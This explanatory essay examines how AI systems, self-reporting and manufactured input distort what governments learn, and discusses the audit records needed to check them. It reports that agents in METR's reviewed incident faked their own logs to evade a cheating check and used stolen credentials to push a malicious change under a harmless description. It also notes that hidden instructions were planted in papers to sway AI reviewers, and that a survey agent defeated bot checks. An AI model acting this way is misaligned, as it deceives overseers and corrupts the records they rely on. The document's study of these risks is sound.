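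To test how complete the record was without trusting anyone's account of it, the reviewers drew 100 messages at random from the board and looked for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. They estimated from this that the transcripts covered a little over 90 per cent of the agents' activity on the board. The transcripts gave no times for individual actions, so the reviewers reconstructed the times and compared them with 20 exact ones from OpenAI. Hugging Face also independently reported cutting off the agents' access on 13 July, which matched the transcripts.

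The choice of records made a large difference. OpenAI had assembled the first set of about 285 transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion. A later set of nearly 1,200 included those of the agents that had used the message board, whether or not they had joined the attack. The reviewers significantly expanded and revised their report as they received more data.

Some of the AI's mistakes went unnoticed for a while. One analysis agent missed a large amount of data when it prepared a chart, and another described nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. Other mistakes were in emphasis. One of the attacking agents had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless description, and the analysis agent that wrote up the episode did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the reviewers had a second analysis agent look again,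 it suggested that the first had been too harsh, because other agents on the message board had approved the change. METR found that Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading.

The reviewers could not rule out that Sol had misled them on purpose. They saw no case of it but doubted they would have noticed. Sol was also an awkward choice of investigator, since about 5 per cent of the attacking agents ran on it. The reviewers could not question the model behind the other 95 per cent because OpenAI had shut it down.

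METR believes that a competent human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the analysis agents' errors, but that nobody could have done the work in six days without the agents. A parliament investigating an AI-run benefits office after a scandal would face the same choice between a quick account with errors it might never find and a more reliable one that arrived years later.

The record was not fully reliable either. In about 7 per cent of the transcripts, agents had faked part of the log to show a command other than the one that ran. The fakes METR found were small and obvious tests, but an automated search had missed some, including one by the agent that started the message board. The agents faked the logs because they expected a scoring system to read their transcripts and disqualify them for cheating. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never switched on such a check.

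## How the people being observed change what the AI sees

People adjust what they write when a promotion, a benefit or their liberty depends on what a reader concludes, much as the OpenAI agents faked their logs. A model can therefore read every document correctly and still give a minister a false picture.

### What happened when China automated its pollution monitors

The best evidence that technology can overcome this problem comes from air pollution in China. VoxDev's *Technology as a tool for governance* (2020) explains that the central government rewarded local governments for meeting targets it had set, but relied on them to report their own progress. Officials could therefore earn the reward either by reducing pollution or by underreporting it.

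China then automated the monitors, on different dates in different cities. Greenstone, He and colleagues (2022), in *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?*, used 654 regression discontinuity designs, which look for a sudden jump in the readings on the day of the switch. Changing the equipment does not change the air itself. A storm might clear the air in one city that day, but storms would not coincide with the switch in city after city.

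Reported concentrations of PM10, airborne particles up to ten micrometres across, immediately rose by 35 per cent and stayed higher. If the air had not changed, a city that had been reporting 100 micrograms per cubic metre really had 135, so the old reports left out about a quarter of the pollution. Online searches for face masks and air filters also rose, which suggests that the old figures had misled residents as well as Beijing.

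Greenstone and colleagues call the earlier information "biased and imperfect". Poor equipment may explain some of the gap, but random faults should make readings too high about as often as too low. In an earlier version of the paper, they also found more under-reporting in poorer cities and in those with dirtier air. Suppose one city has a true reading of 100 and reports 90, while another has a true reading of 200 and reports 120. A minister would think the second city is a third dirtier than the first when it is twice as dirty, and might send it too little help.

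This is a favourable case for the restoration view. An instrument can weigh particles, everyone agrees on the unit, and the ministry knew before it bought the monitors that it wanted to measure PM10. Particles also don't change their behaviour when someone measures them.

People near an air-quality monitor can still influence its readings. According to Chinese press reports, officials in Xi'an entered monitoring stations in 2016 and blocked the air inlets with cotton yarn, and a group in Linfen interfered with six stations about a hundred times in 2017 and 2018. Courts convicted people in both cities. Officials can also send a truck to spray water on the streets around a monitor, which leaves the reading accurate, but only for that corner of the city. These tricks did not cancel out the rise in reported pollution that Greenstone and colleagues found, which lasted through the period they studied.

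### What frightened people leave out

A government that wants to know what its citizens think has to rely on what they write, say and do, and people who fear punishment hold back. *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be* (Farrell, 2023) describes the resulting trade-off. Authoritarian rulers censor people to stop opponents from organising, but the more they censor, the less they learn about who is angry and why. They want to know this because hidden discontent can bring down a government with little warning, as it did in East Germany. Some therefore run opinion polls that only officials may read, or set up petition systems.

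Suppose 40 per cent of the people in a province are angry with the government, but only one angry person in 20 dares to write about it. A system that read every post without a mistake would find complaints from 2 per cent of the population. It would find the same if only 2 per cent were angry and all of them wrote. The share who complain is the share who are angry multiplied by the fraction of them who dare to write, so it cannot determine either number by itself. Reading more posts would only make the 2 per cent figure more precise. If a crisis then leads half of the angry people to write, the share who complain will jump to 20 per cent although nobody has changed their mind.

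In *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*, the political scientist Eddie Yang calls this the "authoritarian data problem" and tests it on censorship software. Such software learns to recognise forbidden posts from examples, and it has few when people have stopped writing such posts. According to Farrell's account of a 2023 draft, Yang took ten million posts from Weibo, a Chinese social network, and scored them with a model that a Chinese social media company had used to rate political sensitivity.

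The software became less accurate as repression increased, especially in political crises. Adding more posts from the censored network barely helped, but adding posts by Chinese-speaking users of Twitter, which Chinese censors did not control, improved accuracy significantly. An authoritarian government can therefore use free discussion abroad to censor its own citizens better.

Yang measured only whether software can recognise a forbidden post. Predicting a protest or estimating how many people are angry relies on much the same posts, so software should do worse at those tasks too, but the experiment does not show how much worse. The Twitter result also weakens the case against newer systems, because a large language model has usually learned from text from many countries. A government that uses one may therefore start with some of the uncensored material that Yang had to add.

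Nathan Law, a Hong Kong activist and former legislator, doubts in *China's AI-Empowered Censorship* (2026) that foreign text can fill the gap, because people inside China use puns, homophones and allusions that may not resemble anything on Western platforms. Human censors therefore still judge the ambiguous cases. In November 2022, people protesting against Covid restrictions held up blank sheets of paper, which contained no text for software to analyze.

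But censorship can also work quickly once the censors know what to look for. In September 2025, microphones at a parade in Beijing picked up Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin discussing organ transplants and living to 150. Law writes that a user of the messaging app WeChat sent a colleague a joke about "immortality", and the colleague never received it. Law advises Chinese people who use Western platforms to write plainly, so that the censors cannot collect new coded phrases from them.

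A ruler can also stay in power without seeing society well. A reader commented under Farrell's article that the Chinese regime has lasted since 1949 and may get by with reports from local officials and informants. That is a fair reason to doubt that bad data will topple the government, but the regime's survival doesn't make its data more accurate.

Censorship also affects what models in other countries learn. According to *Authoritarianism Could Poison AI* (Yang, 2024), more than nine in ten Chinese speakers live in mainland China, and Baidu Baike, a government-backed encyclopedia, has over 27 million entries, compared with 1.3 million in the Chinese Wikipedia. When users asked ChatGPT why Mao Zedong was a great leader, it gave more praise in Chinese than in English.

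*State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports six studies which found that government control of the media already affects models' answers through their training data. Fortune (2026) cautions that this does not show that Beijing deliberately manipulated American companies' models. The effect on a reader could be the same either way. A diplomat in London who asks a model what Chinese people think of a policy may get back phrases that the Chinese government wrote.

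### Looking for ten people in a million

Governments also use AI to search for individual opponents, who are rare. Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, imagine a system that scans a million people, ten of whom are real threats, and is right 99 per cent of the time. It will probably catch nine or ten of them. It will also flag 1 per cent of everyone else, or about 10,000 people, so only about one flagged person in 1,000 is a threat. If officials raise the threshold for flagging someone, they accuse fewer innocent people but miss more opponents. The paper calls this the "autocrat's calibration dilemma".

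The claim that no amount of processing power can stop false alarms from far outnumbering real threats is too strong. In a population of one million, a system that wrongly flagged only one innocent person in 100,000 would produce about ten false alarms alongside the ten real threats. Even if a system flagged 10,000 people, police could run a second, more careful check on them.

Anastasopoulos and Lian accept that AI works well when the police already know who they are looking for. Their better argument is that people adapt while the system improves. Once people learn which words, journeys and friendships attract attention, they use coded language or leave their phones at home. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target.

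Rarity matters much less to a ruler who wants to know the general mood. If 30 per cent of people are angry and show it, a test that is right 99 per cent of the time will count 30.4 per cent as angry. The count will be far off only if angry people hide their anger, and more accurate software does not stop them hiding it.

### Officials who write their own reviews

Local officials have more control over the record than ordinary people do. In 2022, after a corruption scandal at rural banks in Henan province, depositors tried to travel to a protest. Local officials reportedly stopped them by turning their Covid health codes red, a color meant to mark infection risks. Anyone in Beijing who relied on the codes would have mistaken the banking scandal for a health problem.

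How officials distort their reports depends on what leaders ask for. Anastasopoulos and Lian expect officials to under-report incidents when their superiors demand stability and to exaggerate threats when their superiors demand vigilance. If the demand changed from stability to vigilance from one year to the next, a leader comparing the two years' reports might think the country had become more dangerous even if nothing else had changed.

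Even before AI, Chinese officials distorted the statistics used to judge them. Leaders in Beijing judged provincial officials partly by economic growth, which encouraged the officials to inflate the figures. The political scientist Jeremy Wallace compared reported growth with growth in electricity consumption, which had less influence on officials' careers. He found that reported growth exceeded it by a wider margin in years when a province changed leaders. Under Mao, provinces exaggerated their harvests, the central authorities took grain based on those figures, and more than 30 million people starved.

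Farrell and Shalizi, in their paper for the Knight First Amendment Institute, expect the contest to continue if leaders use language models to assess junior officials. The officials can tell their staff what to write in the documents the model reads. Suppose a district's vaccination programme has failed, and its head tells 200 employees to describe "early difficulties" in their weekly memos. A summary that reported 200 accounts of early difficulties would be faithful to its sources and look well supported, even though all 200 came from one instruction.

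Writers can also include instructions to the model in their text. In July 2025 the Japanese newspaper Nikkei reported finding 17 research papers with hidden instructions, some in white text or tiny type, for AI reviewers to give a positive review. A department can remove hidden text by converting files to plain visible text before the AI reads them, but this does not remove a flattering account written in ordinary prose.

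Leaders have some advantages in this contest. A model can compare the memos with the district's vaccine orders, fuel bills and clinic staff rotas, which no ministry has enough clerks to do. Officials would have to keep their story consistent across all these records, some of which belong to people with no reason to help them. But officials could also use a model to look for inconsistencies before sending anything to the capital. Farrell and Shalizi say the outcome will depend on the technology, how leaders use it and how people respond.

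A ministry can check memos about a vaccination programme against physical traces such as vaccine orders and fuel bills. Few such records show whether local staff treat claimants with respect, so the ministry would have to ask the claimants. But lower-level officials in China have sometimes used force to stop people from complaining to the central government.

### When comments cost nothing to write

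Democratic governments invite people to complain, but large numbers of complaints are becoming easier to manufacture. In June 2025 the board of the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air pollution in much of Southern California, rejected rules meant to reduce pollution from gas furnaces and water heaters. The Los Angeles Times later reported that opponents had sent more than 20,000 comments through CiviClick, a company that sells AI-assisted campaign software. When the agency's staff contacted a small number of the people named as senders, at least three said they had not written the comments. The staff received too few replies to show how many of the 20,000 comments were false, and the board may have had other reasons for its vote.

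Fake comments are older than language models. New York's attorney general concluded in 2021 that nearly 18 million of the 22 million comments on a 2017 federal proposal about internet regulation were fake, and that one college student had sent more than seven million of them. Many of the fake comments repeated the same wording, which helped investigators find them.

Language models remove that clue. In 2019 Max Weiss, a Harvard student, used a model far weaker than today's to write 1,001 comments about Idaho's plans for Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. He submitted them to a federal website, where they made up more than half of all the comments, and later withdrew them. In a test, people did no better than chance at telling them from genuine comments.

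A long letter used to be evidence that the writer cared enough to spend an evening on it. Suppose an agency knows from experience that about one serious opponent in 20 writes. Fifty letters then suggest 1,000 serious opponents, and 1,000 letters suggest 20,000. But if a campaign can produce 20,000 different letters, the agency will receive roughly the same number whether there are 1,000 serious opponents or 20,000, so it can learn almost nothing from the count about how many there are.

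A second model that summarises the letters can make this worse. The water commission could tell two campaigns apart by their format. But if the writing model varied the wording and emphasis of every letter, the summary may correctly show that thousands of comments mention cost, safety or consumer choice, and the minister would mistake variety that the campaign added to avoid detection for a range of public opinion.

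Points that only one person makes also become less useful. A model could invent 500 residents like the one who knew that the new road would flood, each reporting a different hazard on a different stretch, and the planners would have to investigate every report to find the real one.

Honest use of AI can also lose information. If the resident asks a chatbot to polish her comment, it may change "the water comes up to my gate every March" to "concerns about environmental resilience". The planners' own system can't recover where and when the flooding happens, because the planners never received those details.

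But a machine-written comment can be genuine. Someone who struggles with written English, or has never written to a government office, may get her point across for the first time with a chatbot's help. If an agency deleted every comment that looked machine-written, it would delete hers along with the forgeries.

### Surveys that machines answer

Surveys can also be manipulated, even though the researcher decides whom to ask. Many recruit volunteers online for small payments, and the researcher never meets them. In 2025 Sean Westwood, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, published tests of an AI agent he had built to fill in online surveys. The agent played invented people with a given age, income and politics, and passed 99.8 per cent of the attention checks that researchers use to catch bots and careless respondents.

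Westwood also calculated that in seven national polls from before the 2024 American presidential election, between 10 and 52 fake answers would have been enough to change which candidate was ahead. The number is small because the race was close. If 805 people in a poll choose one candidate and 795 choose the other, adding 11 fake answers for the second candidate reverses the lead. His tests show what an agent can do, but they didn't measure how many agents are already answering surveys.

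Agents that answer only for the money may be harder to notice than agents that push a candidate. They would give the answers that the model associates with, say, a 60-year-old farmer, and these would look plausible to anyone with the same idea of farmers. If real farmers changed their minds about a subsidy, the agents' answers would stay the same, and a ministry would learn of the change late or not at all.

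### Checking that somebody is there

An agency could accept only one submission from each verified person. This would have stopped the student who sent millions of comments. The total would then show how many people had agreed to put their names to a comment, but not how much they cared, because a campaign could still write the text and supporters would only have to click to submit it.

Verification would also keep some people away. A tenant who wants to report her landlord, or a civil servant who has found a fault in his department's plan, may say nothing if they have to give their names. The government would then lose information because people are afraid to speak, as censors do, although people might fear an employer rather than the police. People without a passport, a driving licence or a smartphone might be unable to comment.

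In 2024 a group of researchers including Zoë Hitzig, one of the economists behind the café model, proposed "personhood credentials". These would let someone prove to a website that she is a real person and has not already taken part, without revealing who she is. A trusted body would still have to issue the credentials, so people without documents would again have difficulty, and some holders might sell or lend theirs.

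An agency can also contact a random sample of the people named on comments, more systematically than the Californian staff did. If all 100 people in a sample confirm that they sent their comments, the rule of three implies that probably fewer than about 3 per cent of all comments are forged. But many people will not answer, and the agency can't tell whether they are busy or don't exist.

Officials could measure opinion more reliably by sending interviewers to a random sample of addresses than by counting comments, which they could still read for facts and arguments. A letter-writing campaign cannot add anyone to a sample that officials draw themselves. Such surveys are slow and expensive, though, and many people refuse to take part. They also depend on people feeling free to answer. In a country where citizens fear the state, an interviewer who asks about the government is likely to hear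 much the same careful answers that people post on Weibo.

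## Who controls the systems and the records needed to audit them

A ministry that sends interviewers to people's homes can keep the interviewers' notes and reread them years later. If it uses a company's AI system to summarise the notes, the summary may be harder to check. The company may hold some of the records an auditor would need, and it may no longer run the model that wrote the summary.

### What an auditor needs

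Suppose a summary of complaints about a benefits office omits that people lose their payments when they move house. The minister learns of the problem from a newspaper and asks an auditor what went wrong. The auditor can check the original letters to see whether anyone complained about it. If people did, the fault may lie in the prompt, the written instructions that the tool sends to the model with the letters, which may have limited the summary to the ten most common complaints. Or the model may have misread the letters. To find out which, the auditor has to run the same letters through the same version of the model, with and without that limit.

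When a government buys access to a model that runs on a company's computers, no single party usually holds everything she needs.

| What the auditor needs | What she can learn from it | Who usually holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Source data | Whether the summary left something out | The department, though the company holds the text it trained the model on |
| Prompts | Whether the instructions caused the omission | Whoever built the tool; the company may add instructions of its own |
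| Model version | Which model wrote the summary | The company, which may tell the department only a product name |
| Test results | How often the system fails, and on which cases | The company for general tests, the department for tests on its own cases, if it ran any |
| Logs | What went in and what came out that day | Whoever stored them, sometimes only for a short time |
| The right to rerun the system | Whether the fault recurs, and what removes it | The company, which decides how long an old version stays available |

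This opacity comes mostly from secrecy, not scale, so a government can reduce it by contract. A government can also add to it, as the Home Office did when it refused to release the prompt of its asylum tool. Homeland Security Investigations, an American agency that pursues smugglers and traffickers, has a strong reason to insist on access, because it may have to disclose in court what its investigators typed into an AI tool and what came back. Before acquiring a tool, the agency considers whether it can audit the outputs and open the source documents, according to FedScoop's *Homeland Security Investigations needs auditable AI, official says*.

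Britain's benefits department also requires suppliers to provide "relevant AI and security evidence", which it assesses against its security requirements, according to a minister's answer in UK Parliament's *Department for Work and Pensions* (2026). But a secure system can still produce a summary that leaves out people who have moved house.

A language model may also word its answer differently each time, so the auditor has to repeat each run and compare the results with the logs. In 2025 an MP asked how the British government ensures that AI in its shared digital services gives reproducible results. The minister cited human validation of high-risk decisions and channels for users to report problems (Parallel Parliament, *Government Departments*, 2025), which are useful but don't let an auditor repeat a run.

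Building a tool in-house removes only some of the dependence on a supplier. The UK government's Consult tool, for example, runs on OpenAI's GPT-4o, according to *From Big Oil to Big Algorithm* by the campaign group Privacy International. Two more government tools, Lex and Parlex, also used OpenAI's models, according to an archived press report, News Sniffer's *UK government rollout of Humphrey AI tool raises fears*. Privacy International says that officials call such arrangements "collaborations" rather than "procurement". If this label keeps an arrangement outside normal purchasing rules, the government might miss the chance to write audit rights into it.

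### When the supplier replaces the model

Companies regularly retire models and introduce new ones. A department's tool may keep sending requests to the same product name while a different model answers them, and officials may see no change on their screens.

Suppose a ministry receives 1,000 complaints a week and uses an AI model to mark the urgent ones. The old model marked 200. Its replacement uses a slightly stricter standard and marks 140. The minister's chart shows a 30 per cent fall in urgent complaints, so she concludes that services have improved and moves staff elsewhere. No official decided to tighten the standard, and the supplier may not know the chart exists.

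The ministry can find the cause by giving both models the same 1,000 complaints. If the supplier has retired the old model, staff can run the new one on an earlier week's complaints and compare its marks with the old model's marks, if somebody kept them. But the logs cannot show how the old model would have handled a complaint it never received. METR's reviewers faced this problem after the Hugging Face attack because OpenAI had shut down the model behind most of the attacking agents.

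Recording the date of every change also helps. A ministry could then check its charts for sudden jumps on those dates, as economists did with China's pollution readings.

The supplier's own government can interrupt the service too. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to suspend access to its newest models (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026, *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*). Informal negotiations ended the restriction within weeks. If an office had to use a substitute model for those weeks, it could not safely compare its figures from that period with the rest of the year's.

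### What the public registers show

Nobody can audit a system without knowing that it exists. Since February 2024, British government departments and the public bodies attached to them have had to comply with the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, according to a minister's answer in Parallel Parliament's *Public Sector* (2025). The standard is a template for publishing information about a tool, including who is responsible for it, how it fits into a decision and what data it uses. When an MP asked in February 2026 whether the government kept a register of AI systems, the technology minister Ian Murray pointed to this standard. In his answer, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Government Departments* (2026), he said it covers tools that "significantly influence decisions or interact with the public".

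A tool that condenses background papers for a briefing does not interact with the public, and its influence on a decision is hard to prove, so departments may leave it out. The Ministry of Defence does not centrally track the use of AI in its policy documents and relies on individual staff to verify AI output, according to a freedom-of-information reply reported in *UK MoD does not centrally track AI use in policy documents* (Thomas, 2026). A defence minister who wanted to know which of last year's papers drew on AI summaries would probably have to ask the people who wrote them.

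The American inventory is more systematic. It lists 3,611 uses of AI, 445 of which agencies classed as high-impact, a category that requires extra precautions. An entry may show whether a system is in use or still in development, when the agency began using it, and which precautions apply. It does not provide the prompts, logs or access an auditor would need to rerun the system.

Agencies also have some freedom to decide which uses count as high-impact. The rules presume that certain uses are, including law enforcement and anything that relies on biometrics, but an agency can decide that a particular use is not. FedScoop, a news site that covers government technology, found that the Department of Homeland Security appeared to do this often. Homeland Security Investigations justifies some of its exemptions by saying that the outputs only support decisions and that staff review them before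 acting. Almost any summary would qualify on those grounds, since an official reads it and then makes the decision, so this exemption could cover most of the systems that shape what rulers see.

The inventories can be late, incomplete or inaccurate. Homeland Security posted its latest update in July 2026, months after the 3 April deadline, FedScoop reports. *DHS's AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* (Levinson-Waldman and Stafford, 2026) argues that the department and its immigration enforcement agency have not met even the minimal standards set by the Trump administration. Two years earlier, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the two cybersecurity systems in the department's inventory and found that one was not AI.

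New York State has trouble tracking AI systems that its agencies do not run themselves. Route Fifty's *New York Is struggling to track its own AI use* (2026) reports that the state's inventory leaves out chatbots in at least seven county social services departments, as well as software that a subcontractor of the children's services agency uses to monitor and train caseworkers. A governor relying on the inventory would miss systems used where poor families deal with the state.

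### Keeping AI out of official documents

Ireland's rules have focused on what government staff may use AI to write. Ged Nash, a Labour politician, asked ministers about their departments' rules, and The Irish Times collected the answers. The departments of agriculture and foreign affairs do not let staff use AI to produce policy documents, speeches or answers to parliamentary questions. The transport department forbids it for parliamentary answers but allows AI to write first drafts of some other documents, which staff must review, edit and approve. The enterprise department permits research, first drafts and "supporting decision making", and holds staff fully responsible for the result.

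These rules make a person answerable for the words that reach a minister or parliament, but they have less effect on what that person read beforehand. The department of further and higher education already uses AI to summarise documents, and the education and social protection departments are testing it for the same purpose. An official could write every word of a memo herself and still repeat an omission from an AI summary of the background papers. The children's department has a rule that is more useful to a minister, requiring staff to disclose AI-generated content, but it might not cover a memo that an official wrote herself from an AI summary. The minister would learn more if every memo listed the AI summaries used to write it and officials kept the original documents on file.

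British officials who draft legislation most often use AI to "check, critique, and otherwise interrogate drafts", according to Parallel Parliament's *Cabinet Office* (2026). A ban on AI-written text would not cover this use. If a model's review did not include a warning that a clause would harm tenants, the finished bill would not show that the warning was missing.

### Caputo's three proposals in one benefits office

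Caputo wants American administrative law to give agencies a reason to keep the records that registers leave out. A hypothetical federal office that decides 10,000 disability claims a month can illustrate his proposals. Its AI system reads each claimant's medical file, writes a summary and recommends a decision, and a caseworker then decides. On 1 July the supplier replaces the system's model, A, with a new one, B.

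Before using the system, the office would have had to compile a "Model and System Dossier" explaining what the system does, what data it learned from and how accurate it is for different groups of claimants. The dossier would also describe attempts to make the system fail and how staff would notice if it became less accurate. For instance, a model trained on claims from before the pandemic might mishandle long COVID. The office would also have to name the officials responsible, log every change, and list the contract's audit rights and anything the supplier refuses to disclose.

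The dossier would have to show whether caseworkers use their discretion. Caputo suggests monitoring how often each caseworker rejects a recommendation and how quickly they approve the rest, since someone who approves a 200-page file after 30 seconds has not read it. The dossier would become part of the official record of the agency's decisions, so a claimant could challenge the agency in court over a gap in it.

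Caputo's rule for model changes would apply on 1 July. The office runs both models on the same 10,000 past claims. Model A recommends approval for 60 per cent and Model B for 59 per cent. This small difference hides a large fall in approvals for the 2,000 mental illness claims, from 50 to 35 per cent, because approvals for the other 8,000 claims rise from 62.5 to 65 per cent.

Caputo would treat a change as material if it significantly affects outcomes, the reasoning behind them or the people concerned, and possibly if it replaces the model's basic architecture. The office would define in advance how large a shift in outcomes counts. This change would fall below an overall threshold of two percentage points, but its effect on people with mental illness should still make it material. The office would then have to update the dossier, give public notice and explain the expected effect of about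 300 fewer recommendations for approval each month among these claimants.

The comparison doesn't show which model is right. Model A may have been too generous. To find out, the office could have experienced examiners decide 200 of the claims on which the models disagree, without seeing either recommendation.

Suppose they discover that Model B rarely treats mental illness as disabling unless the claimant has been hospitalized, though no regulation requires this. Caputo argues that the office has then amended its rule in practice and must follow the legal process for amending it. He ties this duty to changes in the rule's substance, not to software updates as such, because the Supreme Court has barred judges from requiring public comment on changes to interpretive rules beyond what the statute requires.

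Caputo's remaining proposal, which he calls "deference to audit", concerns the courts. Suppose that in October a woman with severe depression sues the office for refusing her claim. The judge would ask whether the office had met a defined set of audit requirements, including independent verification. If it had, the court would presume that the technical side of the decision was reasonable. Caputo does not expect a judge to evaluate a neural network, but he also doesn't want the judge to trust the office merely because it employs experts.

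The woman could still win despite the presumption by identifying a specific flaw, and the fall from 50 to 35 per cent in the office's own dossier would be a good place for her lawyer to start. An office that had tested only the overall approval rate would face a more sceptical judge from the beginning.

If she won, cancelling every decision since July would reopen about 30,000 claims, most of them unrelated to the flaw. Caputo thinks the court may do better to leave the decisions in force and order the office to correct the problem, although he accepts that cancellation may be necessary if a system has systematically refused eligible people. If caseworkers had followed every recommendation, the office would have about 3,900 refusals from those three months to review.

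The proposals would help a minister least with systems that sort incoming mail. Caputo says that a system recommending benefit refusals needs extensive documentation, but one that sorts mail does not. That is sensible if the concern is a claimant's legal rights, but a mail-sorting system can also keep the letters about moving house from reaching the minister.

### Paperwork, staff and secrecy

Agencies already protect themselves with long records, and a dossier could become another. An agency can comply with a duty to publish by copying text that doesn't describe its own systems. Australia's federal agencies have had to publish statements about their use of AI since February 2025, and 112 of 126 had done so by mid-2026, according to ANU Cybernetics' tracker, *How the Australian Government talks about its use of AI*. The tracker also checks for template language, and it rated the health department's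 statement as 0 per cent bespoke.

Caputo accepts that his plan fails if the cost of audits rises as fast as the complexity of the models. He expects it to rise more slowly, because checking work is generally cheaper than producing it and one audit can cover many decisions. If an audit of the benefits system cost $500,000, it would come to about $4 for each of the year's 120,000 claims. But if the supplier changed the model every two months and each change required a full audit, the cost would be $25 a claim. Whether the office can afford auditing can therefore depend on how often the supplier changes the model. The office could keep the cost down by repeating a fixed set of tests after minor updates and saving the full audit for material changes.

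Even with enough money, an agency could choose tests that its system is likely to pass. For example, a dossier that reported accuracy by age and sex but not by illness would look thorough but miss the problem with Model B. To address this, Caputo proposes several kinds of auditor. Units inside an agency know its work but may share its blind spots, so GAO and the agencies' inspectors general would check them from outside, and a central body would examine the systems with the most serious effects. He acknowledges that the outside bodies would need more technical staff.

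Britain has a similar shortage. In a survey for the National Audit Office's *Use of artificial intelligence in government* (2024), 70 per cent of government bodies said that a lack of skills was a barrier to adopting AI. In the ministerial statement *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, however, Narayan (2026) says that the country's AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical specialists and that the government "cannot rely solely" on AI companies to assess the risks. But the institute tests the capabilities and dangers of the most advanced models, and checking whether a benefits tool mishandles mental illness also takes people who know how to decide benefit claims.

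Suppliers may object that disclosure would reveal trade secrets. Caputo would let courts and the challengers' experts examine the material in confidence, and he argues that a system too secret for anyone to evaluate should not decide people's rights. Australia's new rules on automated decisions, which apply from 10 December 2026, require organisations to explain in their privacy policies how computer programs contribute to significant decisions about people. Legal 500's *Automated Decision-Making (ADM)* (2026) explains that organisations can leave out confidential commercial information only if disclosure could harm their commercial interests, not because it might attract criticism. A privacy policy contains far less than an auditor needs, but a government could apply the same test to its suppliers.

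A department has the most power to overcome a supplier's objections before it signs a contract. Once its staff and records depend on that supplier, the department's threat to leave is less credible.

### Models that a government can keep

The developer of an open-weight model publishes the numbers that training produced, so anyone can download and run a copy. If Model A had been open-weight, the office could have kept using it after 1 July, or stored it and rerun a disputed claim years later. The office's engineers could also have examined the model's internal activity. But they would not have known what text the developer trained it on unless the developer had published that too, and the model would still have been opaque because of its scale.

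The department would have to pay for computers, security and engineers, and its stored copy would not improve while commercial models did. Suppose running the copy costs £600,000 a year. The government reported a cost of £240 for sorting 50,000 water responses with Consult, or about half a penny each. At that price, £600,000 would pay for 125 million responses. Few departments could justify their own model on cost alone, so the argument for one depends on control, or on several departments sharing it.

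Some governments will also hesitate to use a model because of where it comes from. In an answer published by the UK Parliament on 26 November 2026, the Department for Work and Pensions said it uses no open-weight models from developers based in China. A government that avoids Chinese developers has fewer models to choose from.

Australia is trying an arrangement between renting and owning. The Australian Department of Finance (2026) describes a trial "model brokerage" that gives agencies access through a central connection to models hosted in the country. Such a broker could log which model version answered each request, a record that individual agencies may not keep. It would still depend on developers for the models, and a fault at the broker could affect every agency at once.

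For some tasks, such as calculating a payment, a department can use rules written in code instead of a language model, though such rules cannot summarise 1,000 letters. In *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration*, Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026) distinguish these rule-based systems from systems that learn from data. An auditor can read a hand-written rule and rerun it easily. But Rystrøm and colleagues warn that thousands of interacting rules can still be too much for anyone to follow, and that a clear rule can be unfair. For example, a rule that refuses benefits to anyone unemployed for more than six months may exclude women who took maternity leave.

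A government could also train its own language model, and would then hold both the training data and the weights. This is the most expensive choice, and it would help the ministry that owns the model more than a parliament investigating that ministry. Legislators would still need a legal right to see the prompts and logs, and there might be no outside supplier to contradict the ministry's account.

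The British government has agreed to develop a strategy to avoid depending on single suppliers, with more open standards and stronger internal capacity, according to the Science and Technology Committee's *Government unable to say how much it spends on digital transformation* (2026). The government has neither promised nor ruled out using the break clause in its contract with the American data company Palantir for a health data platform. It also told the committee that its financial systems cannot produce annual figures for digital spending by department, so ministers will find it hard to compare the costs of renting and building these systems.
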